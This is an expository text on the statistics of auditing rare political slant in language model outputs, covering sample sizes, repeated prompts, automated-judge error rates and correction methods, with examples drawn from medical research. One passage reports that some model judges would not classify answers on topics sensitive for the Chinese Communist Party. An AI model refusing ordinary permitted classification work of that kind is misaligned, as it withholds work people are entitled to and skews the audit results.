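Surgeons and drug regulators use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. For drugs meant for long-term use, the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) accepts 100 patients treated for a year without a serious reaction as reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is at most 3%. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment*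 (2005) generally recommends that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval. If none of them has a particular reaction, its rate could still be 0.2%.

In *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, Beasley and Tamura distinguish two uses of the rule of three that are easy to confuse. After a study of 1,000 patients with no cases of a reaction, the rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 333. When planning a study, the rule calls for 3,000 patients to look for a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000. An auditor who confuses the two might believe that 1,000 answers without slant rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, but at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no slanted answers about 37% of the time.

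The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, while the observed rate is zero. Neither figure helps much in choosing between the agents, because if the new one were as risky as the old, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

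Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the data with what people already believed. If doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, the 167 clean cases would lower that limit to 0.11%. But much of this precision comes from the starting beliefs, and a developer and its critics are unlikely to share them.

An upper limit can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in another calculation. The same paper describes a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, so the cautious-looking limit made the danger seem smaller than the 5.3% chance given by the researchers' best estimate of that rate. Auditors could make a similar mistake after finding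 no slant in 500 answers from an old model. If they took the upper limit of 0.6% as its rate, a new model with a rate of 0.3% would look like an improvement, even if the old model's true rate was 0.01%.

In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) correct another misuse of the rule, treating three as a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate were at the limit of 3/n, a second sample of the same size would contain three slanted answers on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

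A clean sample may also do little to separate two low rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the evaluator's probability for the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 43%. If the two rates are 1 in 10,000 and half that, it takes about 46,000 clean answers to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

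### Four goals at a rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose that the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the auditor wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one slanted answer. The equation for the rule of three now gives n instead of p:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The exact answer is 29,956, or about 30,000 outputs.

One slanted answer proves that the model can produce slant, but it doesn't show whether the slant has a pattern, such as always favouring the same side. An auditor who wants at least three examples needs about twice as many outputs as one who wants a single example. The number of slanted answers in a large sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, so the probability of seeing two or fewer is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2). This falls to 5% when λ is about 6.3, so the auditor needs an expected 6.3 slanted answers to be 95% sure of getting at least three. At a rate of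 1 in 10,000, that takes about 63,000 outputs.

Estimating the rate takes far more. The standard error of an estimated rate, which is its typical error from random sampling, is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. If the auditor wants the interval to extend no more than 20% of the rate itself, then

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

which is about 960,000. Such a sample would contain about 96 slanted answers on average. Precision depends almost entirely on that count, and the hundreds of thousands of neutral answers matter only because the auditor has to go through them to find the slanted ones. If a sample of 30,000 turned up exactly three slanted answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000, and the auditor would know little more than that the slant was rare.

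To find out whether an update has doubled the rate, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the auditor has to sample both versions. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of outputs from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The formula gives about 235,000 answers per version, or 470,000 in all. On average, about 24 of the old version's answers and 47 of the new version's would be slanted. *evalci* (2026), a code library for comparing language models, includes a version of the formula.

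| Goal, at a true rate p of 1 in 10,000 | Formula | Outputs needed | Average number of slanted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% chance of at least one slanted answer | log(0.05) / log(1 − p) | about 30,000 | 3 |
| 95% chance of at least three | 6.3 / p | about 63,000 | 6.3 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% of its value | 1.96²(1 − p) / (0.2²p) | about 960,000 | 96 |
| 80% power to detect a doubling | (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² | about 235,000 per group | 24 and 47 |

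All four numbers are roughly proportional to 1/p, so they would be a tenth as large at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and ten times as large at 1 in 100,000. The roughly 105,000 political conversations in WildChat would be enough to find three slanted answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but far too few to measure the rate or detect if it doubled.

Evaluations in current use are much smaller. The largest of the eight safety test suites Kaur looked at had 2,100 items, but an evaluator needs 4,670 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. A test with AdvBench's 520 prompts had only about 23% power. Yet if none of the 520 answers is harmful, the evaluator can rule out a rate of 1%, because the upper confidence limit on the rate is 0.57%. A test can thus be large enough to show that a model's rate is below some level but much too small to show which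 of two models has the lower rate.

These numbers apply to a single comparison on randomly drawn outputs. Testing many topics at once requires a stricter threshold, and therefore more outputs per topic. Sampling methods that target outputs likely to show slant can reduce the number needed.

### A slight shift in a common outcome

Slant can also be a small change in a common behaviour. Suppose that when users ask about a tax proposal, a model puts the arguments in favour before the arguments against in 50% of its answers, and in 51% after an update. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, the two-group formula gives about 39,000 outputs per group. That is about a sixth of the number needed to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, even though the relative change is much smaller.

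The formula divides the variability of the labels by the square of the difference between the rates. A change of one percentage point is 100 times as large as a change of one hundredth of a point, so its square is 10,000 times as large. But labels that split about evenly are about 1,700 times as variable as labels that are nearly always "no", so detecting the larger change in evenly split labels still takes about one sixth as many outputs as detecting the smaller change in labels that are nearly always "no".

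An auditor who can score answers on a scale needs fewer still. To detect a difference of δ between two average scores when individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In the nuclear-power answers, the average share of text devoted to benefits rose from 50% to 52%, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 10 points. About 390 answers per group would be enough to detect that shift. If the auditor recorded only whether benefits took up more than half of each answer, the share of such answers would rise from 50% to about 58% (assuming that the scores follow a bell curve), and detecting that rise would take about 620 answers per group. Both methods need far more answers to detect very small shifts. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points instead of 2 would take 100 times as many scored answers, or about 39,000 per group.

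### Excess over a background rate

The two-group formula also accounts for a familiar difficulty in drug research. Most harms that a drug might cause also occur in people who never take it, so a heart attack in a patient on a new drug, for example, proves little. According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline, a placebo group allows a direct comparison with the rate at which the event happens anyway, and trials may need more patients when a drug could add to a background rate that is already significant.

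Beasley and Tamura calculate how much larger a drug trial must be when the reaction it is looking for also occurs without the drug. If a reaction affects 1 patient in 1,000 on the drug and nobody on placebo, the trial needs 7,905 patients in each group for 80% power. If 0.5% of patients would have the reaction anyway and the drug raises this to 0.6%, the drug still harms 1 patient in 1,000, but the trial needs 87,851 patients in each group, about 11 times as many. The trial has to be larger because the number of ordinary cases varies randomly, which makes the extra cases harder to detect.

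When there is no background rate, a few cases are enough to show a difference. By Beasley and Tamura's test, with groups of equal size, the difference between six cases on the drug and none on placebo is significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between five and none is not (p = 0.06). Six slanted answers from a new model and none from an old one, in equal numbers of outputs, would also be a significant difference. To have an 80% chance of getting at least six, an auditor needs enough outputs to produce about 7.9 slanted answers on average. If the new model slants 1 answer in 10,000, that means about 79,000 outputs from each model.

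In most audit comparisons, the background rate of slanted answers is above zero. That rate may come from an older version of the model or from a rival model. The table shows the number of outputs per group needed for 80% power to detect the same increase of 1 in 10,000 over different background rates.

| Background rate | Rate after the increase | Outputs per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | about 79,000 |
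| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 100 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 | about 16 million |

The definition of slant therefore affects the size of the audit. A loose definition might count any emotive word as slant, giving a background rate of 1%. If a new model began omitting one side's arguments in 1 answer out of 10,000, the change would be almost impossible to detect against that background. If the auditor counted only answers that omit a side, and the old model almost never did so, 79,000 outputs per group would be enough. The narrower definition misses other kinds of slant, so an auditor may want to count several kinds separately.

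A good record of the old model's behaviour also reduces the number of outputs needed. If a developer knew from many millions of logged answers that the old rate was 1 in 10,000, it would need only about 99,000 outputs from the new model to detect a doubling, instead of 235,000 from each model. But if the users and topics in the old record differ from today's, the comparison would also measure that difference.

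Finding no significant excess does not show that there is none. Beasley and Tamura stress that showing a drug is harmless requires a different kind of test, in which researchers first choose an excess small enough to ignore. In their example, ruling out an increase of 30% or more in an event with a background rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 180,000 patients per group for 80% power, even when the drug has no effect. At a background rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 1.8 million outputs from each version of a model to show that an update had not raised slant by 30%.

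### Why repeated answers to one prompt count for less

An auditor can easily collect 30,000 answers by sending the same 300 prompts 100 times each, but those answers are less informative than single answers to 30,000 different prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, its topic and any effect it has on the model, so their scores tend to be correlated. In one of the paper's measurements, counting every answer as independent would have overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

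The usual correction comes from survey research, where people who live in the same village tend to give similar answers. Let m be the number of answers per prompt and r the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same prompt. If r is 0, answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. If r is 1, they always get the same label. The variance of the total for one prompt is made up of m variances, one for each label, and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of labels. If each label has variance σ², each covariance is rσ², and the sum is

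mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the labels on a prompt's m answers were independent, each with variance σ², their sum would have variance mσ². A correlation of r between each pair of labels multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 100 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so 30,000 answers to 300 prompts are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent answers.

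Correlations in real audits can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, used 120 prompts with 20 answers to each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Suppose that a small share q of prompts can trigger slant, that each of these gives a slanted answer with probability p, and that the other prompts never do. Then r is p(1 − q)/(1 − qp), which is almost exactly p when q is small. If every prompt has the same tiny chance of a slanted answer, r is zero, so repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one. Repeats add nothing when r is 1, as happens if the slant always appears when the user mentions owning a restaurant and never otherwise.

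A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a case in between, in which 1 prompt in 1,000 triggers slant and does so in 10% of its answers. The base rate is still 1 in 10,000. An auditor who drew 30,000 different prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing slant. With 300 prompts and 100 answers to each, the chance falls to about 26%, because the sample probably contains no triggering prompt at all. (Using the effective sample size of 2,750 gives 24%. As Kaur notes, the design effect is only an approximation in this kind of calculation.)

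Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged harmful to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive single answers, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer from the card because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

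### When to add prompts and when to add repeats

If new prompts take no extra effort to get, the auditor should use each one once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a fixed total number of answers. The part of the estimate's variance that comes from differences between prompts grows with the number of answers per prompt, while the rest stays the same. An auditor who samples from real traffic can usually get new prompts this easily, since the logs contain more conversations than anyone could test.

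Prompts that someone has to write and check are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best balance. With N prompts and m answers to each, the variance of an estimated rate is

(1/N) × (B + W/m)

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. More repeats shrink only W/m, whereas more prompts shrink everything. Even with unlimited repeats, the variance can't fall below B/N. In terms of the correlation, unlimited repeats can cut the variance by a factor of at most 1/r compared with one answer per prompt.

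Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between repeated answers to the same question, using 16 models that answered 99 programming problems five times under each of two wordings. The median correlation was high, at 0.744, because a model usually solved a problem on all five tries or on none. Compared with one answer per problem, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Political answers are likely to be much less all-or-nothing, so the method applies to audits for slant better than these figures do.

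If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more answer, the best number of answers per prompt under their formula is

m = √(c × (1 − r) / r)

If a prompt costs as much as 25 answers, the auditor should collect 15 answers per prompt when r = 0.1, but only about three when r = 0.744. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzed a multiple-choice knowledge test and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. For that test, it recommended using every available question first, then spending the rest of the budget on new wordings before exact repeats.

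Repeats are more valuable when the auditor cares about particular prompts. If the aim is only to learn how a model answers 50 particular questions about an upcoming election, B is no longer a source of error, and each extra answer helps as much as it would in an independent sample. Repeats are also the only way to tell whether one wording draws more slant than another. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which studied audits of the brands that models recommend, gives a rule equivalent to 4(1 − r)/r repeats per prompt for a reliable comparison between prompts. With r = 0.1, that is 36. One or two repeats were enough across 250 distinct questions, but for five versions of the same question about gifts, the data were insufficient to determine how many were needed. Żatuchin withdrew his earlier recommendations of fixed numbers of repeats because they were based on synthetic data. He has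 a commercial interest in such audits, but his current advice, to run a small pilot and calculate the number from it, agrees with that of Zhou and colleagues.

A pilot works badly for rare slant. If 1 in 10,000 answers is slanted, a pilot of 1,000 answers will probably contain none, and r can't be estimated from labels that are all the same. The auditor could measure the correlation of something more common, such as the share of text given to each side, but rare omissions may not cluster in the same way. Unless the auditor has good reason to think the slant is random, one answer per prompt is safer.

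If an audit collects more than one answer per prompt, its confidence intervals have to account for the repeats. *evalci* does this by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for methods of this kind, and here each prompt is a group. Ten prompts with 3,000 answers each would therefore be too few, even though they give 30,000 answers in total.

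The design effect does not apply in the same way when an auditor gives the same prompts to two models. A prompt that tends to draw slant will tend to draw it from both, and the auditor can compare the two answers prompt by prompt. *Who Gets Named* gave every model every prompt, and its analysis compared the models more precisely as a result; dividing by the design effect would have corrected in the wrong direction. Sharing prompts can greatly reduce the number needed when slant is conditional. If every prompt that triggers slant in the old version also triggers it in the new one, an auditor could detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with about 79,000 shared prompts instead of 235,000 separate ones for each version. If the slant is random, the two versions will hardly ever slant on the same prompt, and sharing prompts barely reduces the number needed.

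## How errors by an automated judge distort low rates

The sample sizes so far assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Auditors who need labels for hundreds of thousands of answers usually use a language model as the judge, and it will mislabel some of them. When slant is rare, a judge with 99% specificity can make the rate look a hundred times too high, and a judge that misses subtle cases can make it look ten times too low.

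### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels 1,000,000 answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is slanted. The judge flags 90 of the 100 slanted answers. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 answers without slant, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, under 1%, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is called the predictive value. If p is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity,

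predictive value = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. If half of the answers were slanted, about 99% of this judge's flags would be correct, so an auditor who tested it on a balanced set would greatly overestimate how reliable its flags are when slant is rare. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because nearly all the errors come from answers without slant. A judge that caught all 100 slanted answers would still be wrong in 99% of its flags. The table shows the effect of specificity, with the same million answers and 90% sensitivity throughout.

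| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value | Answers without slant needed to support this specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 300,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to the judge. To support a specificity of 99.99%, the auditor needs about 30,000 answers that people agree have no slant, with no false flags from the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one, the auditor needs about 47,000 instead. The answers also have to come from the audit's sampling frame, because a judge that correctly passes 30,000 recipes may still wrongly flag answers about gun control.

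On political material, most of an automated judge's flags can be wrong. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Gemini flagged 43 of 96 answers on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party as politically evasive. A human reader agreed about only 14 of them, a predictive value of 33%. The reader classed about half of the other 29 as partly factual and about a fifth as accurate. The predictive value was even this high only because evasive answers were common in the sample. If 1 answer in 10,000 were evasive and the false-positive rate stayed the same (at least 29 out of 82), fewer than 1 flag in 3,000 would be correct.

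Agreement between judges is a poor guide to accuracy when slant is rare, though developers often use it to validate a judge. If 1 in 10,000 answers is slanted, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect judge on 99.99% of answers. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The two models still disagreed on 8% of pairs, which is 800 times the 1-in-10,000 rate of slant, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

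### Correcting the flagged rate

If an auditor knows how often the judge errs, it seems possible to subtract the errors. Let f be the share of all answers that the judge flags. These flags include slanted answers that it catches and unslanted answers that it flags by mistake:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives f = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

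p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

The correction works in the example if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. The judge flags 1.0089% of answers, and subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.01%. But the auditor has to estimate the false-positive rate. An estimate of 0.98% would raise the corrected rate to 3.2 in 10,000, and an estimate of 1.02% would make it negative. With 10,000 human-labelled answers without slant, the standard error of the false-positive rate would be about 0.1 percentage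 points, which is ten times the true rate. The correction is unstable when the false-positive rate is well above the true rate, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used a classifier to find pairs of similar comments by different peer reviewers. The classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged rate below 3.2% became a corrected rate of zero. In an audit of rare slant, such a zero would mean only that the judge made too many errors for the audit to detect the slant.

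More human labels can stabilise the correction, but the number needed is impractically large. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% with the 99%-specific judge, people would have to label about 120 million answers without slant, even if the judge labelled an unlimited number. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 960,000 answers.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge estimates a rate more precisely than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge that is 90% accurate on both kinds of answer meets this condition only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.993%, which means its false-positive rate has to be lower than the true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose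 the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends that auditors check Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the correction, because the variance grows with the inverse of its square. This check is useful when the outcome is common, but it can miss the problem when the outcome is rare. The corrected estimate in the example is useless even though the judge's denominator is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1.

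Fiedler also warns against estimating a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. For one judge on biology questions, the correction's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, and using shared error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Estimates of rare slant are even more sensitive to such differences. Suppose two models both slant 1 answer in 10,000, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's answers and 1.1% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes more emotively. With shared error rates, the second model would appear to slant about 11 more answers in 10,000 than the first.

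Estimating the error rates separately removes this bias but leaves more uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results for two conditions separately and accounted for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The interval for the difference then included zero, so the corrected result could not support a headline finding.

### What a low flagged rate leaves open

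If a judge flags 0.01% of answers, at most 0.01% of answers can be false positives, but there is no such limit on how many slanted answers it missed. If every flag is correct, the true rate is the flagged rate divided by the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of slanted answers it catches. So if the judge catches only 10% of subtly slanted answers, their true rate is ten times the flagged rate, or 0.1%.

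OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Apart from sampling error, this implies that the judge's false-positive rate across all traffic was below about 0.01%. The rate might be much higher for political responses. If 1% of responses were political and all the false flags fell among them, the judge could have wrongly flagged up to 1% of political responses.

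If the judge's sensitivity were 10%, meaning that it caught only one in ten slanted responses, the true rate could be as high as 0.1% of all responses. If 1% of responses are political, up to one political answer in ten could be slanted. The 10% is an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the judge's sensitivity. The company says it used its reference answers to validate the judge's scores. Reference answers can show whether the judge penalises good answers, but not how often it overlooks subtly slanted ones.

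Some automated judges miss most of the defects that people find. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automated pass/fail check flagged none. No correction can recover the true rate from that result. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

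The judge could detect the defects, but the procedure didn't flag them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125. Its instructions had no category for most of the problems, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check didn't use its scores in any case. A judge of political slant could fail in a similar way if its instructions covered loaded words and personal opinions but not omitted arguments. Auditors should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the rule that turns a score into a flag.

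There is also evidence that models overlook slant itself. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one side's case was notably clearer and more persuasive, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three open models label tweets about abortion. Human labelers classified 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr classified only 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen each classified 43.9%, because all three labeled many opposed tweets as taking no stance. This was one task with small models, and tweets are not chatbot answers, but a judge that made the same error would make a slanted model look neutral.

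### Whether model judges have a political lean

A judge can also miss slant in one direction more often than in the other. Suppose a model slants 50 answers to the left and 50 to the right, and the judge catches 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. It flags 30 left-slanted answers and 15 right-slanted ones, so the model appears to lean left. People who checked only the flagged answers would not find the problem, because every flag is correct.

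*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges, chosen for their different political leanings, on control answers. On a scale where positive scores mean left, they gave a left-leaning answer 50.1 on average, a right-leaning answer −62.3 and a balanced answer 15.5. The judges agreed closely with one another across the study, but they could still have shared an error. With only one balanced answer, it's hard to tell whether the judges placed the centre too far to the right or the answer itself leaned slightly left.

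Information about the speaker can affect a judge too. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated, with language models, an experiment in which human coders had labelled political statements with different party names attached. The party name had biased the human coders' labels only for extreme parties, but it biased the models' labels for centre-left and centre-right parties too.

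Names do not always affect a judge's scores much. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, hid the countries' names from its two judges and found only a minor effect. It also used a main judge from a company whose models were not under test, compared it with a second judge from another developer, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Auditors can copy these checks, though hiding names is harder when the question depends on the name of a party or politician.

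Model judges are more reliable when slant is obvious. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models and people agreed on the direction of the link between sentiment and ideology in news articles on strongly partisan topics. Where the partisan signal was weak, models without special training relied on surface cues that had little to do with ideology. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), models had to pick out the neutral article from neutral, socialist and capitalist versions. They agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

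Averaging several judges doesn't solve this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average scores of three model judges with those of three people on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the human scores. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the judges agreed least, but nudges are likely to be hard to judge too.

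A judge may also refuse to classify some answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* screened 20 models and found that some would not classify answers on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. An auditor who counts those refusals as "no slant" unknowingly lowers the judge's sensitivity.

### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

People can remove most false positives by reading every flagged answer. In the first example, that means reading 10,089 answers instead of a million. To find out what the judge missed, they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers. This is a two-phase design, and it estimates the base rate as

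p = f × (share of flagged answers confirmed) + (1 − f) × (share of sampled unflagged answers found slanted)

Suppose the judge has 99.9% specificity and flags 1,090 of a million answers. People confirm that 90 of the flagged answers are slanted, then read 3,000 of the 998,910 unflagged answers and find no slant. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 unflagged answers could be slanted, or about 1,000 in all. The total number of slanted answers could therefore be anywhere from 90 to about 1,090. To show that the judge caught at least half of them, people would need to read about 33,000 unflagged answers and find no slant.

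A single slanted answer among the 3,000 sampled would represent about 333 in the full set, raising the estimated total from 90 to 423. The auditor should report that total with a wide interval and not dismiss the one answer as a fluke.

Medical researchers often skip this second step. A review of Brazilian surveys, *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, notes that two-phase studies rarely examine a sample of the people who screen negative. In two of the surveys, adjusting for the accuracy of the screening test almost doubled the estimated prevalence. *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia* planned to examine some of the children who screened negative but could not for logistical reasons, so its estimate depends on an assumed sensitivity. An estimate of slant would have the same problem if people read only the outputs the judge flagged.

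Human reviewers are also less alert when slanted answers are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, discuss the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of positive cases as those cases become rarer. In their field experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled images showed the abnormal cells that workers were looking for. Epping and Caplin varied how often such cells appeared in practice items with known answers, and whether workers gave a yes-or-no label or a probability. They recommend including more positives among the practice items, asking for probabilities and then statistically adjusting the ratings. Someone reading 33,000 answers of which almost none are slanted faces a much more extreme version of the problem, so an auditor should mix in known slanted answers and record how many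 the reader catches. People may also disagree about which answers are slanted, and paying closer attention will not resolve that disagreement.

### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor can also combine the two kinds of label without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's flagged rate across all the answers, then corrects it by the average difference between the human and judge labels in a random sample:

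estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) in the sample

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 answers as slanted. In a random sample of 1,000 of those answers, it flags 13%, while people find slant in 9%. The judge's rate in the sample is 4 percentage points too high, so subtracting 4 points from 12% gives an estimate of 8%. This estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rate or political lean, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

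In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if slant is more common in the calibration set than in the answers under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The better method therefore depends on how the auditor chose the answers for people to label. Prediction-powered inference suits a random sample of the answers under test. But if 1 in 10,000 answers is slanted, a random sample of 30,000 contains only about three slanted answers, far too few to measure sensitivity. An auditor who adds slanted examples to measure it needs either the Rogan-Gladen correction or weights that correct for the additions.

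For rare slant, basic prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be worse than ignoring the judge. With 99% specificity and a rate of 1 in 10,000, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a variance about 100 times that of the human labels alone, because the judge's false flags dominate the correction. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) explains that tuning this weight ensures that using the judge is never worse than ignoring it.

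The gain may still be tiny. With the best weight and an unlimited number of judge labels, the judge removes a share of the variance roughly equal to its predictive value times its sensitivity. At 99% specificity that share is 0.8%, so people would still have to label more than 950,000 answers to estimate the rate to within 20%. At 99.99% specificity it is 43%, and they would have to label about 550,000. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out that keeping the judge's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no can also affect precision. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the judge's labels to guide which answers people check, and its intervals remain valid even if the auditor stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

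### When labelling errors change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how such errors affect research findings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the 5% significance level.

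Even GPT-4o, the best model by this measure, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The smallest models led to wrong conclusions about 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels at 53%. The error rate varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

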